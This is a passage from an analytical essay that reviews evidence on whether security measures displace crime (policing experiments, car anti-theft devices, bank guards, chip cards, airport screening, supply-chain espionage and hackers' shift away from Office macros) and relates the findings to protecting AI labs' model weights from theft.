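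The study's firmest conclusion is that the programme did not reduce citywide crime by more than 2 or 3 per cent, or 2 per cent in the published article. At the average rate for untreated streets, the 882 treated streets would have had about 650 reported crimes without the programme, or roughly 1.6 per cent of the city's total. Even eliminating all of these crimes would not have reduced citywide crime by 2 per cent unless other streets had also benefited. The experiment therefore rules out a large diffusion of benefits, but not the possibility that no crime moved at all.

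*Micro Places*, a guide to policing studies from CEBCP at George Mason University, classes the experiment as "very rigorous" and its effects as mixed. Other studies that Blattman and colleagues cite also suggest that people with a strong motive adapt. Mexican drug traffickers moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased, and drunk drivers in India took other routes to avoid checkpoints. In a similar trial covering 384 hot spots in Medellín, however, car thefts fell on and near the treated streets, and by an estimated 11 per cent across the city. Car thieves also want money, so a lasting motive does not always lead to displacement.

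### What the reviews found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, for example with better locks or lighting. These measures resemble a lab's security overhaul more closely than any others in this literature. Of the evaluations' 574 observations on displacement or diffusion, 26 per cent showed displacement and 27 per cent showed diffusion.

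Among the observations that tested for each type of displacement, crime moved to another place in 23 per cent, to another target in 33 per cent, and to another time in 36 per cent. But only 14 per cent of all observations concerned a change of target, and only 5 per cent a change of time. Evaluators may have looked for these less familiar forms mainly where they had some reason to expect them, which could partly explain the higher rates. Another 49 observations concerned changes of method, but Guerette and Bowers considered most of the evaluations too poorly designed to measure these reliably. There is therefore little evidence on the two forms that matter most to an AI lab, a thief's move to another company and a switch from hacking to bribery.

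A count like this doesn't distinguish a tiny shift from a complete one. Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to calculate the weighted displacement quotient, which compares the change in crime in nearby areas with the change in the treated area. Where crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction in the treated area, so the measures still reduced crime overall.

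*Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) pooled 16 studies of policing efforts such as crackdowns and directed patrols. Crime fell significantly in the treated areas. The average change in the surrounding catchment areas was not significant, though it leaned towards diffusion of benefits (a fall in crime there too). A longer report with the same title includes the weighted displacement quotients, which also pointed more often to diffusion than to displacement.

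These studies mostly measured displacement to the next few blocks. A review of measures covering larger areas found 43 studies, none with random assignment, and could pool the results of 20. On average, crime fell in the treated areas, with no significant sign of displacement or diffusion around them.

The newest large review of hot spots policing comes from the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that produces systematic reviews of social policy. It covers 65 studies with 78 tests, and 27 of the studies used random assignment (Campbell Collaboration, *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime*, 2024). The search for studies ended in February 2017. Sixty-two of the 78 tests found noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. The average effect was small, and smaller still in the randomised experiments, but both were statistically significant. Nearby areas were more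 likely to benefit than to suffer.

Some of the same studies appear in several of the reviews, so the reviews' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Even so, they offer very little support for the hydraulic view, on which all blocked crime moves elsewhere. Evaluators still found some displacement in a quarter of the observations on situational prevention, so the reviews do not show that it is rare.

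### Could the studies have missed it?

Displacement is harder to detect than prevention because crimes disappear from a few places but, if displaced, may spread over many. Santiago Tobón, who co-wrote the Bogotá study, gives an example in an interview with Méndez Beck in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Suppose a city has 100 hot spots with ten crimes each, and the police eliminate crime in half of them. If the ten crimes from each treated hot spot spread evenly over 20 neighbouring streets, each street gains half a crime. An evaluator would find a large drop in crime in the treated hot spots and no statistically significant change around them, although all 500 crimes still took place.

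Most hot spot studies are small enough for this to happen. Blattman and colleagues point out that the typical study has fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. They also doubt the precision of the reviews. In one meta-analysis, eight of the 13 estimates of nearby effects had p-values below 0.001, which their own, far larger experiment never achieved. They looked separately at nine of the better studies, those with more than 15 control sites, and found diffusion in six and displacement in three. If diffusion and displacement were equally likely, six or more of the nine studies would show diffusion about a quarter of the time.

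Statistical errors can also exaggerate displacement. In Bogotá, streets in the crowded centre were near a treated street in almost any draw of the lottery, and they differed from streets elsewhere in the city. Thousands of streets therefore behaved statistically like dozens of clusters. To account for this, the researchers reran the lottery thousands of times on a computer to see what effects chance alone would produce. With standard methods, they would have reported a much larger and highly significant displacement effect.

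Reviewers know that standard methods overstate precision, and they often double the margin of error to compensate. Bowers and colleagues found diffusion most clearly in the studies with the strongest designs, which gives reviewers a better answer to the charge of weak evidence. If poor methods were masking a lot of displacement, we would expect the better studies to show more of it.

Most hot spot studies could also miss crime that moves far away, because they follow it for only a block or two, or about 100 to 150 metres. Even the Bogotá researchers could not have detected thieves who crossed the city to a richer neighbourhood, and they cite a study of police operations in Rio de Janeiro's favelas that found crime moving to places that were not nearby. Criminologists reply that offenders like to work near home because they know less about the risks and rewards further away. On this view,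 displacement should be strongest close by, and if it does not appear there, it is unlikely to appear further away. When police cracked down on prostitution in a London park, the women whom researchers interviewed had stopped working because the obvious alternative was too far away.

This reply holds for offenders who walk to the scene of the crime but is much less convincing for those who can reach every target from the same desk.

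Short follow-up may hide displacement too, because offenders need time to find an alternative. In Bogotá the researchers measured crime only during the eight-month programme, and in Jersey City observation ended a month or two after the police effort did. One of the few studies to trace the timing of displacement looked at a scheme that gated the alleys behind houses, where burglars had been getting in. Burglars started using front doors and other entrances more often, but not immediately. Total burglary in the area still fell substantially, so this delayed tactical displacement cancelled only part of the gain. The evaluators could detect it only because they had tracked how burglars got in over a long period.

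The limitation hardest to fix with better statistics is the kind of offender studied. Most of these studies concern people who commit crimes close to home, often on impulse, with little money or planning. Many give up easily, which a spy service is unlikely to do. When researchers in the early 1980s asked burglars what they did after finding a target too difficult, only 43 per cent said they would look for another, and some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day.

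Nick Tilley, a British criminologist, makes a good general argument against total displacement that does not depend on the type of offender. He asks whether crime would rise if everyone removed all their locks, alarms and other security. If it would, then adding security must reduce crime. The argument does not show how much crime a single improvement displaces when the neighbours leave their own security unchanged. None of the policing experiments closely resembles that situation, though later studies of cars, banks and payment cards do.

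Tobón concludes that the results depend on context. Concentrated policing can deter a lot of crime and displace little if offenders have no lasting or financial motive. If they do have such a motive, it works better where the profitable opportunities are few and cannot move, or where offenders respond strongly to the risk of arrest. The best AI models are few, but they can be moved, because a lab can put a copy of its model on a cloud host's machines in another country.

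## What happened when only some cars, banks and cards were protected

Governments and companies have several times added protection to some cars, bank branches or payments without adding it to similar ones nearby. Thieves could then choose between a hard target and an easier one of the same kind, much as they could if one AI lab overhauled its security and its rivals did not. Some of these cases are natural experiments, in which something other than the risk of theft, such as a car's date of manufacture, determined which targets got the protection.

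### Steering locks

A steering column lock jams the steering wheel when the driver removes the ignition key. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) compares the lock's effects in three countries. West Germany acted first and had the broadest rule. From July 1961 it required an anti-theft device on every new car and every new motorcycle capable of at least 25 kilometres an hour, and it gave owners of older vehicles until mid-1962 to fit one. Britain relied on a voluntary agreement with manufacturers that covered only new cars, starting with new models in 1970 and including all new cars from 1971.

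In *Crime as Opportunity*, published by the Home Office in 1976, Patricia Mayhew and colleagues studied the British agreement using samples of London police records of stolen cars from 1969, before the locks, and from 1973. The share of stolen cars that were up to three years old fell from 20.9 to 5.1 per cent, although such cars' share of all cars on the road rose slightly, from 34 to 37 per cent. Among commercial vehicles and motorcycles, which had no comparable new requirement, the share of thefts involving new vehicles rose from 19 to 22.5 per cent, so thieves had not simply lost interest in new vehicles.

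The risk to a new car fell to about a third of its 1969 level, while the risk to an older car nearly doubled. Mayhew and colleagues concluded that the locks had probably redirected some thieves to older cars.

The data cannot show how many thefts the locks moved from new cars to old ones. The figures imply that thefts per car in London rose by about half over the four years. If the locks only moved thefts, that rise would have happened without them. If they moved none, thefts per car would have nearly doubled without the locks, as they did among older cars, so the locks prevented a good many. The data fit both accounts and anything in between.

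The same report compared Britain's disappointing total with a 62 per cent fall in German car theft between 1960 and 1963. Webb later found that this comparison was wrong because only the 1960 figure included motorcycles. Thefts of all motor vehicles fell by 20 per cent, and nobody knows how much of that fall was in car theft. Even so, German car theft per vehicle on the road kept falling through the 1970s, while theft from inside cars grew rapidly.

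Some German thieves may have turned to mopeds and motorcycles, which accounted for 70 per cent of all vehicle thefts by 1980. The slowest mopeds were exempt from the rule, so their share of thefts could reflect displacement to unprotected vehicles. But the locks also worked badly on motorcycles, since a thief could force the handlebars or lift the front wheel and roll the bike away.

A law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets then cut these thefts sharply, because a thief without a helmet was easy to spot. Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing criminal opportunity*, another Home Office report, put the fall at around 100,000 thefts within six years. They cited evidence that some thieves moved to cars and possibly bicycles, but not enough to offset the fall. Webb saw no return to car theft. One explanation he considered is that protecting every car at once had destroyed a car-theft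 "culture" among German teenagers, whereas British teenagers could keep stealing older cars.

Protection in Britain spread only as people replaced their cars. In 1973 thieves took one in 32 of London's unprotected cars. Mayhew and colleagues expected 81 per cent of the city's cars to have locks by 1980. Thieves would then have to take one in 13 of the unprotected cars to steal as many as before. Mayhew and colleagues doubted that owners and insurers would tolerate that rate.

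Vehicle theft in England and Wales levelled off after 1980, rising only from 169 to 204 per 10,000 vehicles over the decade, while thefts from inside vehicles doubled. But police recovered a shrinking share of the stolen cars, which suggests that joyriders gave up more readily than people who stole cars to sell.

### Engine immobilisers

An electronic immobiliser stops a car from starting without its own key, even if a thief joins the ignition wires. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. Manufacturers began complying early, and the share of new cars with one in the Netherlands rose from about 20 per cent in 1994 to 100 per cent in 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2016), in *The engine immobiliser*, estimated that the device reduced Dutch car theft by 40 per cent after accounting for thefts displaced to cars without it. Preventing one theft meant fitting immobilisers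 in 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700 in total.

An earlier draft, van Ours and Vollaard (2013), follows 24 popular car models from 1995 to 2008. Different models got the immobiliser in different years, so the researchers could separate its effect from those of a car's age and year of manufacture and of the general trend in theft.

Thieves stole cars with an immobiliser about half as often as otherwise similar cars without one. That gap overstates the protection, because it also grows when thieves turn to unprotected cars. To separate the two effects, van Ours and Vollaard compared theft of unprotected cars before and after a protected version of the same model went on sale. Their estimates imply that the immobiliser cut the risk to cars that had it by about 37 per cent and raised the risk to cars that did not by about 30 per cent. The draft treats its coefficients of −0.72, −0.46 and +0.26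 as percentages, but they are differences in logarithms, which convert to −51, −37 and +30 per cent. The gap is well established, but how much of it comes from each effect is less certain, and the rise for unprotected cars is only just distinguishable from chance.

These two effects may also explain why a partial measure can look useless for years. If every car starts with the same risk and the two effects stay constant, the extra thefts of unprotected cars outnumber the thefts prevented until about 45 per cent of cars have the device. This calculation is rough, but it agrees fairly well with results elsewhere. Morgan and colleagues estimated when half the vehicles in each of seven countries had immobilisers, and compared the change in recorded thefts over the five years before and after that point.

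| Country | Year when half of vehicles had immobilisers | Change in thefts over the five years before | Change over the five years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 2000 | −33% | −41% |
| Scotland | 2000 | −31% | −35% |
| Netherlands | 2000 | −5% | −44% |
| Sweden | 2000 | +9% | −39% |
| Australia | 2000 | +9% | −46% |
| United States | 2006 | −2% | −34% |
| Canada | 2006 | −6% | −46% |

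In Australia, vehicle thefts kept rising until 2001, more than a decade after the first immobilisers appeared. Morgan and colleagues think other pressures on crime outweighed the early benefit while thieves still had plenty of unprotected cars to choose from. But none of the seven countries has a control group, and other crimes were also falling in some of them. In England and Wales, vehicle theft began to fall in 1993, when fewer than 5 per cent of vehicles had immobilisers, and unprotected cars became safer along with protected ones. Morgan and colleagues tentatively attribute between a quarter and a half of the decline there to immobilisers.

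The Dutch data also suggest that thieves' choices depended on whether they could tell which cars had immobilisers. An immobiliser is invisible from the street, but thieves could estimate a car's age from its Dutch number plate and learn which models had the device. For example, the Peugeot 205 never had one as standard, while its successor, the 206, did. Thieves stole the last cars built without immobilisers less often than older unprotected cars, probably because they could not distinguish them from the first cars built with the device, which looked almost the same.

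Immobilisers cut theft by about half among small, cheap cars but by only about 15 per cent among executive models, and the second estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Executive cars had been at much greater risk of theft to begin with. Van Ours and Vollaard suggest that most people who stole small cars wanted a ride home, whereas professionals stole the executive cars and had good reason to find another way to steal them.

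Some of those professionals began to steal keys from changing rooms, restaurant coats and owners' homes. About ten years after immobilisers arrived, thieves also learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. Total theft stayed low, so only a minority can have adapted. But Morgan and colleagues point out that breaking into a house for the keys, or robbing the driver, does more harm than taking a parked car. In the notation used earlier, few thefts were displaced (M was small), but each did more harm (k) than the theft it replaced (h).

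### LoJack, hidden and advertised

LoJack is a radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. American thieves could not tell which cars had one, because owners put no sign of it on the outside. The system reached Massachusetts in 1986 and South Florida in 1988, and it covered 12 markets by the end of 1994. Ayres and Levitt used this gradual expansion in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* to test whether a hidden device protects other people's cars.

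They found that car theft fell sharply in the central cities of LoJack markets and less in the rest of the state, while other crimes barely changed. A National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, gives declines of 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles and Long Beach after LoJack arrived. Every three devices installed prevented about one theft a year. Buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit, and most of the rest went to car owners who had not bought a device.

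These effects are surprisingly large for a device that was typically in fewer than 2 per cent of registered vehicles after five years in a market. Ayres and Levitt argue that the effects were large because a few people handled very many stolen cars. A workshop that dismantles hundreds of stolen cars a month for parts will soon take in one with a transmitter, and the police will follow the signal there.

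Morgan and colleagues checked whether car theft began to fall when LoJack arrived. It did in Boston, where theft fell from 1986 even though violence kept rising until 1991. The timing fits less well elsewhere. Miami's car thefts continued to rise for several years after LoJack arrived, and New York's had already been falling sharply for three years by then. Of the ten LoJack states they examined, vehicle theft had peaked in four before the device went on sale. LoJack may well have reduced theft in some cities, but it cannot have started the national decline.

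In Mexico, Ford openly installed LoJack in certain new models in some states but not others. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) compared theft across models and states, using records from an insurers' association whose members held over 80 per cent of the car insurance market. The risk of theft fell by 48 per cent for cars with LoJack. But for every 100 thefts that LoJack prevented, 18 more thefts of the same models took place in states where Ford had not installed it.

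According to Morgan and colleagues, theft of other cars in the LoJack states hardly changed. Some thieves evidently preferred to find the model they wanted in another state rather than take a different car nearby. A spy service that wants one particular AI model might behave the same way.

### Guards at Italian banks

In Italy in the 2000s, the average bank branch had about a 7 per cent chance of a robbery attempt each year, and about 8 per cent of branches had a uniformed guard outside. *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement* (Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, 2021) used ten years of records on robberies and on the hiring and dismissal of guards. It found that a guard lowers a branch's chance of being robbed by 35 to 40 per cent, but that more than half of the robberies deterred this way move to nearby branches without guards.

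The effect of guards is easy to miss in a nationwide comparison. Banks post guards where robbers are active, so branches with guards suffered almost as many robberies as those without. In a 2019 version of the paper, Maheshri and Mastrobuoni therefore divided the map into squares and compared branches within the same square. The estimated effect of a guard grew as the squares shrank, then settled at around four percentage points for squares 25 kilometres wide or less. This levelling off suggests that the comparison had removed most of the local differences in risk.

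They then measured how a branch's risk changes with the share of neighbouring branches that have guards. In their preferred analysis, which uses squares 500 metres wide, 100 guards prevent about 3.4 robberies a year at their own branches and cause about 1.9 at unguarded branches nearby. The net reduction is 1.5 a year, less than half of what the guarded banks would see at their own branches. Squares two kilometres wide or larger showed no statistically significant displacement, probably because robbers do not treat all the branches in a large area as substitutes. An evaluator who compared whole cities would have missed the displacement, whereas researchers usually worry about looking too close to the treated area.

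The displaced robberies do not seem to have moved to guarded branches. The evidence for this is weaker, because in the preferred analysis the difference between guarded and unguarded neighbours could be due to chance. Banks also chose where to put their guards, which could distort the results if they knew something about local robbers that the researchers did not.

If displaced robbers do avoid guarded branches, a guard is worth more to a branch whose neighbours already have one. Neighbouring banks may then either all hire guards or all go without. In 2000, both branches had guards in over 40 per cent of the nearest-neighbour pairs where at least one did, about twice the share expected by chance. This could simply be because neighbours face the same robbers. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni's simulations suggest that guards cost more than they save in most of Italy, but that requiring them could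 pay off in some dense urban areas.

### Chip cards

Card fraud is more like the theft of an AI model than car theft is, because the criminal copies data and leaves the original in place. A magnetic stripe holds fixed data, so anyone who reads it can make a working duplicate. A chip generates a new code for each purchase, so a copied card does not work in a terminal that requires the chip. British banks and shops switched to chips and PINs in the mid-2000s. Most American shops switched only after October 2015, when card networks began charging the cost of counterfeit fraud to whichever party, bank or shop, had not adopted the chip.

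The switch left two gaps. Cards kept their stripes to work in older terminals, so criminals could copy a British card and use the duplicate in a country without chip readers. The chip also did not protect purchases online or by telephone, where the buyer only supplies the card's details. British losses from cards used face to face in domestic shops fell, but losses from cards used abroad and from remote purchases rose. In the United States, counterfeiting declined after the change while online fraud grew.

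These comparisons over time have no control group, and online shopping was expanding quickly in both countries, so some of the growth in online fraud would have happened anyway. Morgan and colleagues call this "switching", a change in what criminals do that a protective measure did not cause. The rise in fraud abroad is harder to explain without the chip, because a criminal with a copied British card had little other reason to send the data to another country.

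Criminals could exploit either gap without finding a different victim, because they could reach the same account through whichever terminal or website required the least proof. A lab and its cloud host share this weakest-link problem.

### When theft moves

Theft moved most where thieves could see which targets were protected and could find a similar unprotected one nearby. Italian bank robbers could see the guard and often had another branch within a few hundred metres, and more than half of the prevented robberies moved. Mexican thieves knew which Fords had LoJack, but the nearest unprotected car of the same model was in another state, which may be why only 18 per cent of the thefts moved there. In the United States, where thieves could not tell which cars had LoJack, unprotected cars became safer.

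Secrecy alone does not explain the American result, because LoJack also leads police to the thief. A thief who cannot tell which cars have it therefore has reason to steal fewer cars of every kind. A hidden immobiliser only delays the thief a few minutes before he tries the next car. A lab's hidden defences would protect other labs, as LoJack protected other cars, only if they exposed the intruder or made the stolen goods unreliable.

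Measures that covered nearly every target at once left thieves with fewer unprotected targets to switch to. When Britain made helmets compulsory for motorcyclists in June 1973, thefts of two-wheelers in London fell by 24 per cent in a year, while thefts of other vehicles rose by 35 per cent. Mayhew and colleagues accepted that displaced motorcycle thieves might account for a small part of that rise. Forty years later, Apple added a lock that stopped thieves from activating stolen iPhones, and almost 80 per cent of iPhones had it within three months. Thefts from the person in England and Wales had risen by 7 per cent the year before, and fell by 24 per cent the year after. Other types of crime showed no matching increase, but Morgan and colleagues did not establish whether pickpockets took other things instead.

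Newly built homes in the Netherlands do not fit this pattern. The country has required burglary-proof windows and doors in new homes since 1999, so only some homes are protected, and burglars can easily recognise which ones. Van Ours and Vollaard, in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, found that the rule cut the annual burglary rate in new homes from 1.1 to 0.8 per cent. They found no clear increase in older homes, and burglars seemed to avoid even the older homes right next to new ones. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni suggest that the burglars may have gone further away, where the study would not have found them. Another possibility is that burglars judge a whole street at a time and skip it if many of the houses look difficult.

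Immobilisers eventually reached almost every car, but the thieves who persisted turned to stealing keys. Immobilisers, like steering locks before them, seem to have stopped joyriders and other casual offenders more reliably than professional thieves.

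## How terrorists, spies and hackers responded to stronger defences

Terrorist groups, spy services and organised hackers have more money and patience than even professional car thieves, and many pursue the same goal for years. If displacement is usually partial only because ordinary offenders give up easily, defences should displace more of these groups' attacks. But the evidence about them is weaker because researchers can't randomly assign defences such as metal detectors. Most studies instead compare attacks before and after a new defence.

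### Metal detectors and fortified embassies

In January 1973 the United States began screening all airline passengers for weapons, and many other countries soon followed. Hijackings fell sharply. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined whether terrorists switched to other kinds of attack. Enders and Sandler expected them to, because terrorist groups economise on scarce resources much as firms do, as Enders explained in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*.

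They used quarterly counts of each type of transnational terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. Comparing averages before and after 1973 would be misleading, because attacks come in waves and one type can rise or fall with another. Their method, vector autoregression with an added term for the policy, predicts each type of attack from the recent numbers of every type. In its general form,

yₜ = a + A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₙyₜ₋ₙ + cDₜ + eₜ.

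Here yₜ lists the number of attacks of each type in quarter t, a is a constant, and the A terms describe how well past attacks of each type predict present ones. D is 0 before the policy and 1 afterwards, so c is the immediate change in each type that past attacks do not explain. The last term, eₜ, is random variation.

The long-run effect can be larger than the immediate one. Suppose a policy immediately adds two kidnappings a quarter, and half of each quarter's increase carries over to the next. The increase is then two in the first quarter, three in the second and 3.5 in the third, and approaches four.

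After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell. But kidnappings and assassinations rose, and so did barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. Terrorists apparently switched from taking hostages on planes to taking them elsewhere. The detectors also seem to have protected diplomats (a diffusion of benefits), perhaps by making it harder to fly to another country with a gun.

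CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, summarises Lum, Kennedy and Sherley's 2006 meta-analysis of five such studies. On average, airport security prevented 6.25 hijackings per unit of time (P in the notation used earlier) and added 6.8 attacks of other kinds (M). Both changes were statistically significant, but the combined effect was not. No review of ordinary crime found nearly as much displacement relative to the crime prevented.

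The figures probably exaggerate the displacement. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they largely covered the same events. They also had no control group, so anything else that increased kidnappings after 1973 would look like displacement. In Argentina, for example, guerrillas were kidnapping foreign executives for large ransoms at about that time, for reasons that had little to do with airport screening. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) addressed part of this problem by following only groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. It found a complicated mixture of displacement and diffusion across methods, targets and weapons.

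Hijackers faced other new deterrents besides metal detectors. Landes noted in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* that the authorities caught every American hijacker from 1973 to 1976. Courts gave those convicted between 1972 and 1974 an average of almost 30 years in prison. Seven of the 68 offenders since the third quarter of 1971 had died in the attempt. In February 1973 Cuba, a favourite destination, agreed to punish hijackers or send them back.

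Whether stronger security deters hijackers seems to depend on their motive. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) confirmed that new attempts became less likely once airports had metal detectors and police at checkpoints. But the policies it examined significantly reduced only hijackings by non-terrorists, such as fugitives and extortionists. Terrorists committed a minority of hijackings, so a modest effect on them would have been hard to detect. Still, if the detectors did little to stop terrorist hijackings, they can hardly have caused a large rise in other kinds of terrorism.

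The number of attacks is also a poor guide to harm. A hijacking endangers everyone on the plane and a kidnapping usually endangers only a few people, but an assassination always kills somebody. Sandler told the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that attackers who bypassed protected buildings and went after people may have done people more harm with fewer recorded attacks.

The United States improved security at its embassies from 1976. Enders and Sandler found that, in the long run, barricade missions became rarer and assassinations more common. Embassy walls protect diplomats only while they are inside. The evidence for this change in tactics is weaker than the evidence for the effect of metal detectors. Of the 28 findings on protecting embassies and diplomats in the meta-analysis by Lum and colleagues, three showed a fall in terrorism, six a rise and 19 no clear change.

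Enders and Sandler also looked at the Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which included two new laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986. The policy had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests, even though the threat of retaliation should in theory protect every target at once.

### Spies who went through suppliers

Spy services often reach a well-protected organisation through one of its suppliers. To call this displacement, we need some sign that the spies would have attacked the organisation directly if that had been easier, because the supplier may have been their first choice.

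The clearest case began at RSA, an American security company that made SecurID tokens. These small devices display a login code that changes about once a minute, and employees of thousands of organisations had to enter it along with a password. In March 2011 RSA announced that hackers had stolen information about the system. In May, hackers used that information to attack Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor. Lockheed said it stopped them before they took any customer, programme or employee data. In 2012 Keith Alexander, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), told a Senate committee that China was behind the theft from RSA.

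Information about login tokens is useful mainly for getting past them, so the hackers very likely went to RSA because its customers had become harder to break into. RSA concluded that they were after defence secrets. This is good evidence of displacement, though there is no public evidence that the hackers had already tried Lockheed and failed, or that Lockheed was their only intended victim. Thousands of organisations had bought the same product, which made each of them harder to attack individually but meant that a thief could weaken them all by breaking into RSA.

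China stole many of the plans for the F-35, an American fighter aircraft, after the United States had spent more than $50 billion on its intellectual property. Many companies had worked on the design, and the hackers broke into some of the less secure ones, then used that access to get into others. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at the AI company Anthropic and now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, gave this account in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Some F-35 data had also travelled far down the supply chain. In a separate theft in 2016, hackers took about 30 gigabytes, including some of that data, from an Australian subcontractor with around 50 employees, only one of whom worked on IT.

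The subcontractors held copies of parts of the design, so they would have been worth stealing from even if Lockheed, the main contractor, had been an easy target too. There is no public evidence that spies turned to them after failing elsewhere. This is Hirshleifer's weakest-link problem without displacement. Spies were already stealing from the subcontractors, so better security at Lockheed would neither have sent them there nor protected the design. The Pentagon later wrote security rules for its suppliers.

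Strong defences had even less to do with A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined the Dutch engineering firm FDO in 1972. FDO was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriched uranium with centrifuges. In 1974 FDO sent Khan to Urenco's plant at Almelo to help translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. Around the same time, after India tested a nuclear device, he offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and suppliers' names, and Pakistan based its enrichment programme on them.

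Khan had his job at the subcontractor before he had any known plan to steal, and Pakistan had not first tried and failed to get into Urenco some other way. The subcontractor mattered because it gave a foreign employee access he should not have had. It sent him into the Almelo plant, so a better fence there would not have stopped him.

The most recent case looks, at first sight, the most like displacement. In March, Microsoft (2025) reported a "shift in tactics" by Silk Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group it had tracked since 2020. The group had often broken in through its victims' unpatched servers and network devices. Since late 2024, Microsoft had also seen it steal digital keys and credentials from companies that provide cloud applications, data management and control of privileged accounts. It used them to enter the networks of those companies' customers, mainly state and local governments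 and IT firms, where it looked for material such as documents on American policy and law enforcement investigations. CyberInsider linked the report to the December 2024 breach of the US Treasury, in which hackers got in through the Treasury's remote-support software and Silk Typhoon was a suspect.

Microsoft did not say why the group had turned to suppliers. The group's usual victims may have become harder to break into, but one supplier can also give access to many customers, which would be attractive however weak the customers' defences were. The group was also still attacking companies directly in January 2025, when it exploited a previously unknown flaw in a product they use for remote access. Microsoft described the group as opportunistic and quick to exploit any vulnerable device its scans found, which suggests that stronger defences had not made it give up direct attacks.

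Public cases are also an unreliable guide to how often spies use suppliers. According to Ladish, most state attacks go undetected, since most targets on leaked NSA lists never appear in public breach reports. A failed attempt on the main target is the best evidence of displacement, but it is particularly unlikely to become public because the victim may not notice it and has little reason to announce it.

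### A change of method within months

Attacks by hackers who want money are better documented than attacks by spies, because they are constant and security companies count them. For years, many of these hackers emailed Office documents containing macros, small programs that can install malicious software if the recipient agrees to run them. Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would block an older kind of Excel macro by default, and in February 2022 that it would also block the main kind by default in files from the internet. The changes reached users during 2022.

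Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* tracked the response in email campaigns that the security company had analysed. Between October 2021 and June 2022, the use of attachments with macros fell by about 66 per cent. Computer Weekly reported that campaigns using the main kind of macro fell from just under 70 in October to just over 21 in June. Over the same period, the number of campaigns using Windows shortcut files or container files, which hold other files, rose by nearly 175 per cent.

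Use of shortcut files alone rose by 1,675 per cent, though from a very low base. At least ten of the groups that Proofpoint tracked had started using them since February. Some hackers used container files to deliver malicious software directly, and others used them to get the same macros past the new block.

The macro block had a lasting effect. Computer Weekly reported that by mid-2023 macros had barely appeared in the campaigns Proofpoint observed that year. IBM independently measured a 93 per cent fall over a year in spam carrying documents with the main kind of macro. No single method replaced macros. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes hackers trying one file type after another, and copying successful groups within weeks or months.

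This was almost pure tactical displacement. The same groups kept emailing the same kinds of victim and changed only the attachment, starting before the block had reached every user. It is less clear whether the new campaigns replaced all the old ones, because the percentage increases have different starting points from the decrease. Individual groups also distort the numbers, as when Emotet, a single large operation, caused a spike in older Excel macros in March 2022. Most importantly, none of these companies published a count of infected victims. The block may have reduced infections even if the number of campaigns stayed the same, since hackers had to abandon a reliable method for ones they were still testing.

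### Changes of target are slower and harder to see

A hacker can change an attachment in an afternoon, but attacking a different kind of product means learning how it works and finding new flaws in it. Google's annual count of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has issued a fix, gives some idea of which products hackers choose. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) is the latest count.

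| Zero-days exploited | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Business products, such as firewalls and server software | about 36 | 36 | 43 |
| Operating systems for computers and phones | 33 | 31 | 39 |
| Mobile devices (mostly part of the row above) | 17 | 9 | 15 |

The 2023 figure for business products comes from ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025), which reported an earlier Google count of 98 zero-days, 37 per cent of them in such products. Google has since revised its totals slightly.

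The share of zero-days in business products rose from 37 per cent in 2023 to 46 per cent in 2024 and 48 per cent in 2025, which Charrier and colleagues call a structural shift. The share in browsers fell to less than a tenth in 2025, a record low and far below its level in 2021 and 2022. Hackers may have given up on hardened browsers and moved to badly defended firewalls, but these figures alone don't establish that.

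The counts only weakly support the idea that attackers moved from consumer products to business products. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of zero-days in business products hardly changed. Their share rose because the number in consumer products fell by about 20. If attackers had simply moved, the number in business products should have risen by roughly as much. In 2025 both numbers rose.

These counts also depend on which attacks are detected. Charrier and colleagues believe that browser makers' defences are working, but also that attackers have become better at hiding, which would make browser attacks look rarer than they are. Routers and security devices usually lack the software that detects intrusions on ordinary computers, so the 14 zero-days found in such devices in 2025 are probably an undercount.

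Attackers' targets also depend on what they want. In 2025, Google for the first time attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell hacking tools to governments, than to states' own espionage groups. Just over half of the espionage groups' zero-days were in security products and devices at the edge of a network. The surveillance vendors kept targeting phones and browsers, because their customers want to read a particular person's messages, and breaking into a company's firewall doesn't serve that purpose.

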